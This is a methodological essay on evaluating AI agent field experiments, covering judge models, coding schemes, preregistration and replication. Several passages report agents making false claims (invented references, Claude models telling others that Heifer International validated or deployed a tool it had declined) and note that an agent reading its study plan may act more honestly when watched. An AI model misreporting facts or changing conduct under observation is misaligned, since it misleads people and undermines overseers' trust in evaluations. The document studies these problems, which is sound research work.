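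The comparison of references relies less on the judge. Searches of publication registries, including searches by title, did not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is fake, but the agent's list needed more checking.

*Transect* states that the case study can't establish how good the agent is at research, whether the labels are valid, or what effect the operator's messages and the scaffold had. Answering these questions would require several runs on several tasks, labels from independent experts, and a statistical model of the differences between runs.

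### Docent and Atlas

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is better suited to asking new questions about many logs. Kirgis and colleagues used it to look for faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark, then checked each task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average chance that an agent succeeded in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

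Those figures imply that agents passed the removed tasks only about 1.6% of the time, so dropping them would have nearly doubled the average whether or not they contained errors. The conclusion that the benchmark understated the agents' ability therefore depends on the 25 errors being real. The search also began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which is a good way to find unfairly hard tasks but would miss tasks that are too easy.

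*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps researchers understand the decisions behind a finished run, using a tree that shows which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat workspace, and reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and took less effort. These are the participants' own ratings, so they don't show that the researchers reached more accurate conclusions with Atlas. The case study of Transect didn't test reviewers.

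### How the analyst's choices change a finding

The unit of coding can decide which of two agents looks more honest. Suppose each sends 500 messages in 50 conversations:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False messages | 20 (4%) | 10 (2%) |
| Conversations with a false message | 2 (4%) | 10 (20%) |

Agent A sends twice as many false messages as Agent B, but Agent B misleads five times as many customers. The choice between these measures should depend on whether the researchers care about false messages or misled customers.

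The rubric can matter just as much. In one case that Tekofsky describes, OpenAI's o3 couldn't find some data and noted in its memory that it would use "synthetic" data instead. This would count if the criterion were planning to make something up, but not if it were planning to mislead somebody. The AI Village's count of 64 could have been much higher or lower depending on which criterion the review used.

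A judge's errors can make two agents look different when they behave the same. Suppose two agents each make false claims in 20% of their conversations, and the judge has 98% specificity. If the judge's recall is 90% for one agent but 60% for the other because the second agent's writing is harder to follow, the measured rates are 19.6% and 13.6%. Correcting both rates with the average recall would not remove the false difference, so researchers need to validate the judge separately on each agent.

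Three judge models, two rubrics and two units give 12 possible analyses. A team that tries all 12 and reports only the most striking one can mislead readers even if every number is correct. The team should choose its main analysis in advance, then report the range across the other 11 and how many of them reverse the conclusion. If Agent B looks worse in 11 of the 12, the finding is fairly robust to these choices. However, all 12 results come from the same logs, so they are not independent confirmations.

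The team should also rerun the main analysis unchanged to learn how much the labels vary between identical runs. With Transect, this requires an empty cache. Otherwise, the software may reuse the judge's earlier answers, which would make the results look perfectly stable. Transect can also replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If many labels then change, the judge may have relied more on a name like "hypothesising" than on its definition.

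### Stated reasoning as evidence of intent

Coders can check an agent's statement against an invoice, but they have no such record of what the agent intended. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector* that testing a deception detector requires clear, unambiguous examples of both honest and deceptive behaviour. Without such examples, researchers can measure whether judges agree about intent, but not how often the judges are right.

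If an agent writes that it will invent a web address and then reports one, its reasoning is fairly good evidence of intent. That reasoning is part of the model's input when it acts, so the plan may well have influenced the action, but the agent might have invented the address anyway. Researchers could test this by removing the plan from copies of the log and letting the agent continue from the same point.

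The absence of a stated plan to lie is much weaker evidence of honesty. The charity Heifer International declined to use a tool that the AI Village's agents had built, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 then told other organisations that Heifer was deploying it globally. Tekofsky found no intent to lie in the reasoning, although Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation.

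A count of stated plans is best read as a lower bound on deception. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, uses a similar standard. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, Apollo confirms a case only if the model reasons explicitly about strategic deception, so ambiguous cases don't count.

Instead of asking coders to judge intent directly, a coding scheme can ask about the evidence for it one question at a time:

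| Question | Opus 4.1's claims about Heifer | A Twitter name that o3 made up as a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information false? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the agent have known? | Yes, its notes recorded the rejection | At first, but its later notes may have omitted that the name was made up |
| Did the falsehood serve its goal? | Yes | Not obviously |
| Did it state a plan to mislead? | No | No |

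The third question helps separate exaggeration from random error. If an agent's errors were equally likely to overstate or understate its work, 20 false claims would all overstate it only about once in a million times. But a habit learned from promotional writing could produce the same pattern without any plan to deceive.

Researchers can also design a study to record an agent's intentions before it acts. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents play repeated games and separately recorded their private intent, public announcement and final action. These records can show whether an agent already planned to break its word when it made the announcement. A shop's scaffold could prompt the agent for a private plan before each negotiation, although the prompt might change how the agent behaves.

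For the Heifer emails, researchers could run a simpler test of whether the agent forgot the rejection. They could copy its history up to just before it wrote one of the emails, add a reminder of the rejection to half of the copies, and have the agent continue from each. If the agent made the false claim just as often with the reminder as without it, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

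## Preregistration and pre-analysis plans

Without a dated record, readers cannot check a team's claim that it chose its main analysis before seeing the results. Researchers use four kinds of advance commitment.

| Commitment | What the team fixes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Hypotheses, design and analysis, in a dated public record | Before the results are known |
| Pre-analysis plan | The exact variables, exclusions and statistical tests | Before analysing the data |
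| Registered report | A full plan, which a journal reviews and accepts | Before results exist |
| Published forecast | The result somebody expects | Before the results are known |

Preregistration and pre-analysis plans overlap. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, researchers generally register their pre-analysis plans on a third party's website. But a plan can also stay private, and a registry entry can contain much less detail than a plan. Duflo, Katz and colleagues report that by February 2019 only about one-third of the randomised trials in the American Economic Association's registry had added a separate plan.

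A registered report also prevents a journal from rejecting a study because its results are dull. A journal that has accepted a study of an AI shop will still publish it if the shop breaks even and there are no amusing incidents.

People can make a forecast without committing to a method for evaluating it. Luna and the founders of Andon Market disagreed about how soon the shop would make a profit, but neither forecast specified whether the cost of running the model would be deducted.

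### Twenty chances to find something

Suppose two models are equally good at running shops. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference between them. If a team does 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A researcher can easily reach 20 analyses without noticing, for example by combining five outcome measures, two rules for excluding unusual days and two possible starting dates. If the analyses were independent and each used a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. The chance is lower here because the analyses use the same sales, but it can still be far above 5%.

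A team can bias its results without being dishonest. For example, it may sincerely decide to exclude the first two weeks because they were chaotic, even though it would have kept them if they had favoured the model it expected to win.

Readers can apply the Bonferroni correction only if they know how many analyses the team tried, and a plan written in advance helps establish that number.

### Two opposite stories from 236 villages

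A field experiment in economics shows how much freedom researchers have without a pre-analysis plan. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) evaluated a development project in Sierra Leone. The project gave 118 villages, chosen at random from 236, grants and help organising themselves, with rules to involve women and young people in decisions. The researchers measured 334 outcomes.

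Casey and colleagues agreed with the project's staff on a list of hypotheses in 2005, before the project began. In August 2009, while the follow-up data were still being entered, they archived a detailed plan that grouped the outcomes by hypothesis. They then tested the average effect for each group. The project improved local infrastructure and economic conditions, but they found no evidence that it changed how villages made decisions.

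They also showed what they could have written instead. By selecting from the same data, they put together two opposite stories about the project's effect on village institutions:

| | "The project weakened institutions" | "The project strengthened institutions" |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes selected | 6 | 7 |
| Example | Villages were 12 points less likely to be able to produce a tarpaulin the researchers had given them | Villages were 14 points more likely to take minutes at meetings |
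| Example | Turnout in local elections was 4 points lower | Membership of women's groups was 6 points higher |

Every number in both stories is accurate. The study tested 62 outcomes for collective action and 82 for the involvement of marginalised groups. Seven in each set were statistically significant, when chance alone would give about three and four, respectively. Of these 14 effects, seven were positive and seven were negative, so a researcher who expected either direction would have found support for it.

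A pre-analysis plan prevents researchers from choosing convenient results, but it doesn't ensure that they choose a good test. *Highly Powered Analysis Plans* later reanalyzed the study using tests designed to detect effects more easily, which meaningfully changed the study's conclusions.

The World Bank's qualitative study of the project had no registered plan and found much more positive effects than the study that had one. In *A pre-analysis plan example*, Miguel uses this contrast to argue for plans but concedes that it is hard to tell whether selective reporting was involved. The two studies also used different methods, which could explain some of the gap.

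### What agent studies have registered

No open-ended agent field experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known to have a registered plan. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for registered studies of AI agents since June 2025 found none. The searches didn't cover study registries or most organisations' websites, so one may exist.

Anthropic's main write-up of Project Deal mentions no preregistration, although the study ran many tests. It estimates Opus's price advantage as a seller in two ways, one using only the 44 items that sold once through each model and the other using all 782 sales. Both methods are reasonable and it was good practice to report both, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic tried a third and didn't report it. Anthropic also had Claude read the interviews and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. A pre-analysis plan could have set Claude's instructions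 for that judgment in advance.

The closest example from the search is a more controlled experiment in which people and AI agents chose between roads. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) publicly registered its plans for the human participants. For the runs with only AI agents, it fixed the main hypotheses and the classifier by freezing the code before the runs in August. The paper states that this was not a public preregistration. A code freeze can stop a team from departing from its plan, but outsiders have to trust the team about when the freeze happened.

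The word "preregistered" also has looser uses. *Transect* applies it to a fixed vocabulary of labels, which analysts write before they analyse a run but need not publish. In CRUX's second experiment, the term described part of the agent's assignment rather than a commitment by the researchers. The agent was asked for a method that would survive a "pre-registered falsification test".

### Proposals from machine learning

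*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such experiments. Researchers would register exact model versions, the full text of prompts, rules for handling refusals, and the instructions for any model that grades results. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried beforehand.

To show why preregistration matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number they have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some versions the models' estimates moved away from the number, and in others the models showed a stronger effect than people usually do. A researcher could have reported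 "consistent" anchoring in models from three companies by choosing the right versions.

Vaccaro's main concern is that running another version of an experiment takes only seconds and costs pennies. This applies less to long field experiments, because nobody can secretly run a three-month shop 2,430 times. But reanalysing the shop's logs is quick and cheap, so most of the undisclosed searching for a favourable result would probably happen during analysis.

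Long runs also need rules for events that a short experiment can avoid, such as a broken fridge or a new model version. Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which researchers specify beforehand how early results will change the later design. This suits a shop well, since a team could build and validate its scanners on logs from a dry run, then freeze them before the main run. Dubois and colleagues wrote their log analysis guide mainly for exploring existing logs, but they say most of its steps work equally well for testing a hypothesis.

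Vaccaro argues that publishing code can't replace preregistration, because the final code doesn't show which versions the team abandoned. Some machine-learning researchers think code is enough, since anyone can use it to rerun the experiment. It is even less of a substitute in a field experiment, which nobody can repeat with the same customers under the same conditions.

### The objection from surprise

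The main objection to preregistering these studies goes like this:

1. The value of open-ended field experiments lies in surprises.
2. Nobody can list surprises in advance.
3. So preregistration is useless for them.

Open-ended agent experiments produce some findings that nobody planned to look for, such as how the agent in Project Vend responded to a request for onion futures. But many of the claims people take from these studies answer questions the team could have written down before starting, like whether a shop made money or whether a café did better with GPT than with Gemini.

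A team can plan how to look for surprises even if it can't predict particular ones. For example, it can commit to reading 20 random log passages a week and to reporting every action that fits none of its categories.

Under Vaccaro's proposal, a team divides its report into a confirmatory part, which tests what it planned to test, and an exploratory part, which can contain anything else. The conclusion assumes that a plan stops researchers from reporting anything it doesn't mention, so the two premises wouldn't be enough to support it even if both were completely true.

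Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, repeats a joke by the economist William Easterly in which Columbus needs a pre-analysis plan. The evaluation finds that sailing west has no effect on reaching the Indies, nobody may mention America because it wasn't in the plan, and the funding ends. The joke is a good argument against ignoring unplanned findings. But Columbus kept insisting that he had reached Asia, and a clear definition of the main outcome might have helped him see that he had not.

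Olken makes a more serious version of the objection, which is that there is often no money for a follow-up study to test exploratory findings as hypotheses. Readers who dismiss those findings therefore lose knowledge that nobody will replace. In agent experiments, the model may also have been withdrawn before a follow-up can be run.

Whether a finding from the logs needs further data depends on the claim. If the log shows that an agent tried to hire a security guard, no second study is needed to show that this happened. A claim about how often agents do this does need new data, but the team may be able to get some from the same run. For example, it could explore the first six weeks of logs, register a hypothesis, and test it on the last six. This would show whether the pattern persisted in those shops, but not whether it would appear in others.

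### What a team can fix beforehand

Olken suggests that two programmers given the plan separately should be able to prepare the outcome data without asking questions and get the same answer. "We will compare the shops' performance" fails this test. For an agent study, seven things are worth specifying in advance.

**The main outcome** needs a formula, a time window and a data source. Naming only one also avoids the correction for multiple tests.

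The stopping rule matters because checking results repeatedly raises the false positive rate. If a team compares two equally good models after each of ten equal batches of data and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time.

Exclusions are hard to foresee. Olken describes a study of scholarships in Kenya in which several schools withdrew after lightning struck one school and some local people connected the strike with the charity running the programme. A plan could not reasonably have listed that event. A team can instead specify that the main analysis includes every shop and that any exclusions are made only in an additional analysis.

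**The intervention policy** states what staff may help with. Without one, they may gradually become more generous to the agent they like.

**The coding scheme** includes the categories, the judge model's exact version and its instructions.

**The upgrade policy** states whether models, prompts or tools may change, and when.

Preregistering the number of runs to be reported stops a team from publishing only its best ones. If an agent's shops break even on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, a team that runs six and publishes only the best will report a profit of about $1,270 on average.

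### Costs of preregistration

A short plan might take a week to write, but a registered report could take months to get through journal review, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one in the plan. Teams can reduce the delay by having reviewers approve a design once and reusing it for each new generation of models. The plan can also include a rule for choosing models, such as "the highest-ranked model from each of two named companies on the day before the draw".

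Trying to plan for every possible result wastes time. Olken imagines a study with ten follow-up analyses, each with three possible results that determine the next question. Covering every path would take 3^10, or 59,049, analyses. Some early pre-analysis plans in economics were over 50 pages long. For most agent studies, a plan of a few pages with one main outcome would be better.

Preregistration can also become a formality if a team registers a vague plan, ignores its plan, or explores first and then registers whatever worked. Disclosing earlier trials helps, but a dishonest team can lie about those too. Even honest researchers may not report everything they planned. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2024) designed a trial involving about 400 registered economics studies to find ways to improve such reporting.

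Olken also suspects that manipulation is less common in economics than critics fear, partly because referees ask for extra checks and other researchers can obtain the data. Companies publish many agent field experiments on their own websites without either safeguard, so a pre-analysis plan would probably add more credibility to those experiments than to economics papers.

An agent with web access may find the study's pre-analysis plan. If it reads that two people will check 300 of its messages for false statements, it may become more honest than usual, or at least more careful. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues had the same problem with human participants, who could have read the study's registry entry. They put the details in a time-stamped plan and kept it hidden until the trial ended.

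A team without access to such a registry could publish only the plan's hash, a short fingerprint that reveals later edits. But it could also prepare 20 secret plans, each with a different main outcome, and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. It should therefore announce publicly that the study has one plan, with one hash. Outsiders can't criticise the design beforehand if the plan is hidden, so the team should show it to a few of them in confidence.

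### A plan for six shops

The following plan is for an invented study that compares two models in six similar shops over three months.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model runs a shop more profitably in the same scaffold? |
| Models | Model A and Model B, in exact dated versions |
| Assignment | A public random draw on 22 February 2027 gives three shops to each model |
| Main outcome | Each shop's net profit over 90 days from 1 March, including rent, wages and model usage, with unsold stock at resale value and refunds counted for 30 more days |
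| Main analysis | Model A's average profit minus Model B's, with a 95% interval that treats each shop as one observation |
| Other outcomes | False statements in 50 random messages per shop; minutes of human help |
| Runs reported | All six, plus a description of two one-week dry runs |
| Stopping rule | Day 90. A shop closes earlier only if it runs out of money or endangers somebody, and its remaining rent still counts. Nobody compares the models before day 90. |
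| Exclusions | None in the main analysis |
| Interventions | Staff do physical work, legal formalities and repairs, and block illegal or harmful actions. They give no business advice and record everything they do. |
| Coding | Two people who don't know which model wrote a message follow the attached scheme |
| Upgrades | None. Urgent security fixes go to all six shops on the same day. |
| Model withdrawn on day 61 or later | The comparison ends for all six shops on the last full day before the withdrawal |
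| Model withdrawn before day 61 | The team reports all six shops but makes no main comparison |
| Exploration | Ten random episodes per shop, and anything else of interest, labelled as exploratory |

If the provider withdraws Model A on day 70, the team compares all six shops over days 1 to 69. Model A's shops can then continue with a successor, but the team reports those weeks separately because combining them with the first 69 days would measure a mixture of two models. Letting only Model B's shops run to day 90 would give them three more weeks to recover their set-up costs.

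The early end is unlikely to be timed to favour either model, because the provider presumably doesn't choose the date based on the shops' profits. That assumption is weaker if the provider also runs the study. The 60-day minimum is a judgment call, meant to keep the result from mostly favouring whichever model spent less at the start.

There are 20 ways to assign six shops to two models, three to each. If the models were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 10 chance that one model's three shops would all beat the other's three. Even that result would be only modest evidence of a difference, so the plan is to report an estimate with an interval rather than a verdict.

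### Reporting departures from the plan

Something will go wrong over a three-month experiment, and sticking to the original plan can then make the study worse. Casey and colleagues recommend allowing some flexibility, provided researchers are fully transparent. While writing their paper, they added a twelfth hypothesis by grouping outcomes already in the plan. They disclosed the change and reported results corrected for testing 11 hypotheses and for testing 12, so readers who disliked the addition could ignore it.

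The team should leave the original plan online and add dated amendments. For each departure, it should report what it had planned, what it did, why, and what it knew about the results when it decided. The last item matters most because a change made before anyone has compared the models is nearly as credible as the original plan. For example, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* discloses that some attempts to complete or replace mixed groups of people and agents received approval only after the first outcomes were known.

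Where possible, a team that departs from its analysis plan should report both the planned result and the revised one, starting with the planned one. Suppose two models run three shops each, and a burst pipe closes one of Model B's shops for 20 days. Model A's shops make $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. Model B's other two shops make $2,500 and $1,500, and the flooded shop loses $4,000. The plan counts every shop, so Model A leads by an average of $3,000 per shop. Without the flooded shop, it leads by $1,000. The team may believe that $1,000 is the better estimate, and it can argue for that, but readers need to know that the flooded shop accounts for two-thirds of the planned lead.

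Leaving out a planned analysis is also a departure from the plan, and one that is easy to overlook. If the plan included a count of false statements and the coders never finished it, the report should still list the count and explain why it is missing.

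## Replication across runs, teams and model generations

A good plan makes a single study more credible, but only new runs can show whether its result would happen again. A replication uses new runs to test an earlier finding, while a reanalysis re-examines the logs or data of an existing run. The more a replication differs from the original study, the broader the claim it can test, but the harder it is to explain a conflicting result.

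| Check | What changes | What it can overturn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of the same logs | The analyst and often the method | Miscounts, wrong labels and conclusions that ignore part of the log | Whether the run was typical |
| Repeated runs by the same team | Chance | A result that came from one lucky or unlucky run | Mistakes in the team's own scaffold or scoring |
| Close replication by another team | The people and their software | A result that depended on details the first team never reported | Whether the finding holds for other tasks |
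| Conceptual replication | The task, setting or measure | A claim that the finding is general | Which change mattered, if the result differs |

Kapoor and colleagues use "replicability" to mean reanalysis, the term used in the table. A reanalysis is more convincing if the analysts had no part in the original study. *Transect*, for example, analyses a log from CRUX's second experiment, but one of its four authors also co-wrote the CRUX #1 paper.

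Replicators also need to decide what counts as a successful replication. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can replicate social science studies, gives a common criterion, which is that the new effect is statistically significant and has the same sign as the original. This is a poor criterion for small studies. In Project Deal, the stronger model's price advantage for sellers had a p-value of 0.03. Even if the true effect equals that estimate, a repeat of the same size would be significant only about 58% of the time. Estimating the difference between the two results, with an uncertainty interval, is better.

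### One experiment built twice

The most careful recent replication of an agent study comes from the laboratory. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. Two agents each had half of the same calculation. The prompt presented the store as part of each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. The main measure was how often any agent read another agent's note.

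A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without seeing the original code or results. The researcher first wrote new prompts (a conceptual replication), then received and used the original prompts (a close replication). Both sides exchanged hashes of their files before sharing outcomes.

| Model | Original | Close replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
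| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | No valid runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The results of the close replication mostly matched the original results. The rate for GPT-5.4 mini fell by 28 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 46). For GPT-5.4, 49 of the 50 runs were lost because the software could not use the model's replies. Anyone who counted those 49 as runs without coordination would have wrongly concluded that the original finding was false.

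The conceptual replication alone would have suggested a much weaker effect. Small differences in wording can matter a lot here. In a later extension, removing "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the software. A replicator with only a summary of the prompt could easily leave out such a sentence.

Abrahamsson and colleagues disclose that the two researchers belonged to the same group, and that the one responsible for the original version reran most of it after seeing some early results from the replication. This doesn't affect the extension, because both researchers fixed its design beforehand.

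### Why nobody can repeat a field experiment exactly

Running a shop or a fundraiser, unlike solving an arithmetic problem, will be a different task next year. Websites, prices and seasons change, and researchers could not usefully repeat a seasonal task such as MMM-Bench's Santa Picked Up in February. Providers also withdraw models, so pinning a version helps only while the provider still offers it.

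Agents can also read about earlier runs. The CRUX #1 logs are public, so an agent that repeats the task could look up how its predecessor got through Apple's forms. Kapoor and colleagues note that internet access makes it hard to tell whether an agent is skilled at a kind of task or found one particular solution online. Blocking those pages would help, but the agent may already have learned about the run in training.

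The people an agent deals with may also remember earlier runs and respond differently to later ones. Apple received a warning about CRUX #1 before publication and may have changed how it reviews apps since. If a new agent failed to get an app approved, it would be hard to tell whether the agent was worse or Apple was stricter.

The AI Village's second charity fundraiser had several of these problems at once. The chat was closed, the audience was less excited, and the agents had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village. Tekofsky also points out that the first AI-run fundraiser can happen only once.

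A result that recurs despite a new season, new customers and a new team is probably robust, but if it doesn't recur, any of these changes could be the reason. The drop from about $2,000 to $510 is therefore good evidence that the first total doesn't predict later ones, but very poor evidence about which models are better at fundraising.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A permutation test is a simple way to compare two models using a few runs. If the model made no difference, each result would have been the same under either label. Researchers therefore list every way of dividing the results between the two models, and the p-value is the share of those divisions that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

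With one run per model, the two results can be divided between the models in only two ways. Both give a gap of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is always 1. With n runs per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2 / C(2n, n), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n results from 2n.

Researchers can also run the models in matched pairs, for example in the same office during the same month. A sign test counts how many pairs each model wins. With n pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 2^n.

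| n | Smallest p-value, n runs per model | Smallest p-value, n matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 (2/252) | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

A two-sided sign test needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in Minecraft, uses five paired runs for its headline results, so a sign test would not be significant even if all five pairs favoured the same condition. Pairing is still useful because it removes differences between offices or months, and a test that uses the size of each difference can benefit from that.

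MMM-Bench has five businesses per model, and Andon Labs lists each one's loss, so anyone can run a permutation test comparing two models. There are 252 ways to split the two models' ten businesses into groups of five. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 64 of these splits produce a gap in average loss at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.25. For Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, only 4 do, so p = 0.016, just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167 for comparing three pairs of models. Astra's advantage over Neon is therefore fairly convincing if each model's five businesses were independent, but its advantage over Claude could easily be chance.

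The smallest possible p-value shows only what a study could find in the best case. To plan a study, researchers need its power, the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose one agent succeeds in 50% of runs and another in 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, the approximate number of runs per agent is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

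where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and p̄ is their average. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.8 and p̄ = 0.65, n is 39, or 78 runs in total. At the price of CRUX #1, about $1,000 per run, the comparison would cost $78,000. At the price of Anthropic's C compiler, about $20,000, it would cost $1.56 million. Detecting a smaller difference, between 50% and 60%, would take 774 runs and cost about $774,000 or $15.5 million.

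Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could cut the cost of CRUX #1 by about 90%. The 78 runs would then cost about $8,000, but they would still put 78 nearly identical apps in Apple's review queue.

Small artificial tasks are far cheaper. The second researcher in the shared-store study paid $43.60 for the extension's 800 runs, or about five cents each.

### Comparing generations in the AI Village

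Tekofsky concludes that the Village's agents from late 2025 substantially outperformed those from early 2025. That is very likely true, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the newer models from the effects of nearly everything else that changed.

| Period in 2025 | Agents | Hours per weekday | Some of the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 4 | 2 | Raise money for charity, organise an event, sell merchandise |
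| July–September | 7 | 3 | Play games, hold debates, run an experiment on people |
| October–December | 10 | 4–5 | Reduce poverty, write blogs, play chess |

Nobody knows how the spring agents would have done at chess, or whether the winter agents could have drawn 23 people to a park. The scaffold and the staff's guidance also changed between the two periods. Failures are somewhat safer to compare, because an agent can make the same mistake, such as inventing a contact list, under almost any goal. Tekofsky notes that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's tendency to hallucinate resources, but GPT-5.2 had only recently joined, while o3 had been observed for months.

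The comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7 is much cleaner, because both worked on the same goals at the same time. If each chess match and museum exhibit were an independent event, two equally fast agents would produce a gap at least as large as Opus's 15 matches to Sonnet's 8 about 21% of the time. The figure is about 8% for exhibits (18 to 8) and about 2% for the combined totals (33 to 16).

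This is reasonable evidence that these two agents worked at different speeds, though it relies on a doubtful independence assumption. A chess match takes two players, so an agent's count depends partly on how fast its opponents move. To compare the models themselves, researchers would need to run several fresh copies of each rather than give the same two agents more goals.

Keeping an older model as a reference would also have made the second fundraiser's results easier to interpret. Sonnet 3.7 raised most of the money in 2025. If it had taken part again in 2026 with its own donation link and raised very little, the audience would have been the more likely explanation for the drop. The models would have been a more plausible explanation if Sonnet 3.7 had raised much more than the new agents.

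A robot dog provides a more stable setting than an audience. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight employees into two teams, one with access to Claude, and asked them to program a robot to fetch a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. The following June, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported three trials in which Opus 4.7 worked with almost no human help. It averaged under 10 minutes on four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361.

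Three successes against three failures would give a p-value of 0.10, but the evidence for real progress is stronger than that because the times varied little between trials and the older model failed at an identifiable step that the newer one completed. Neither the human teams nor Opus 4.7 got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

The new trials don't replicate the original finding that Claude helps people, because no people did the tasks this time. That finding still depends on one team per condition. The eight people were randomly assigned, but they worked in two teams, so they didn't produce eight independent results.

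### Designs that make repetition possible

One way to replicate a run is to start several copies of an agent from the same state. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran 13 copies of an agent on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. Twelve recorded a jumping technique in their notes. The other did not, and it never reached a raised platform. A single run would have had a 1 in 13 chance of showing only this exception.

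Running parallel copies of an experiment is useful only if the team reports all of them. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns that differed only in their models. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes, while in the Grok 4.1 Fast town, all ten were dead within four days. The team ran each configuration "several times" and found the broad pattern consistent, but it reports only one representative run of each. A table of survivor counts for every run would have made the claim of consistency much easier to check.

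Copies in the real world also need separate markets, so that they don't compete for the same customers.

**Several sites** provide those separate markets. Suppose profits vary between sites with a standard deviation of σₛ, and between runs at the same site with a standard deviation of σᵣ. With S sites and R runs at each, the standard error of the average is

√(σₛ²/S + σᵣ²/(SR)).

If the standard deviation is $1,000 between sites and also $1,000 between runs at the same site, 12 runs at one site give a standard error of about $1,040, while one run at each of 12 sites gives about $410. Adding sites therefore usually reduces the error more than adding runs at one site. When two models run at every site, though, site differences that affect both equally cancel out of the comparison.

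Project Vend's machines in three cities don't amount to a study of this kind, because Anthropic kept changing the system throughout.

Frozen snapshots let later runs use the same world. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online survival game whose rules and content are fixed for each "season". In the October 2026 study, 14 agents, each on a different model, entered a new world together for seven hours. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.7 and the runner-up 47.6. With only one run, it is unknown whether that order would recur, and Lin and colleagues say that repeated runs are still needed. Because the agents shared a world, one agent's actions could also affect another's score.

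Starting every run from the same snapshot of a world can make results look more general than they are. *MC-EvoBench* varies the agents' random seeds but uses only one Minecraft world, so its runs show how much agents vary in that world but not how they would behave in others. Researchers should save snapshots of several worlds and test each model in all of them.

Simulation with field checks uses simulation for repeated runs and field experiments to test the simulator's predictions. A team could run two models 40 times each in a simulated shop, publish a prediction of which will earn more and by how much, and then test it in six real shops. Six shops are too few to confirm a small difference, but they can show that a simulator is badly wrong. If the team adjusts the simulator to match those shops, the match doesn't count as confirmation.

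Teams can share the cost of replication by pooling small studies. Suppose six teams each run one matched pair of shops, with the same two models and the same definition of profit. If the same model makes more profit in all six pairs, the sign test gives p = 0.031. At $1,000 a run, each team pays $2,000. The teams have to agree on the measures first and publish every pair, because leaving out one unfavourable pair would make the result look much stronger than it is.

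### Independent repeats so far

No independent team is known to have repeated Project Vend, Andon Market or the AI Village. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the vending machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, but Andon Labs was behind all of them. If the company's scaffold or its way of choosing staff affects the results, it could do so in all of these projects.

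Bottleneck Labs' work is the closest thing to an independent repeat. Its seven agents made no revenue in 72 hours, and all fifteen businesses in MMM-Bench lost money in 77 hours. The similar results make it less likely that one company's scaffold caused the poor performance, but the businesses, budgets and most of the models differed between the two experiments.

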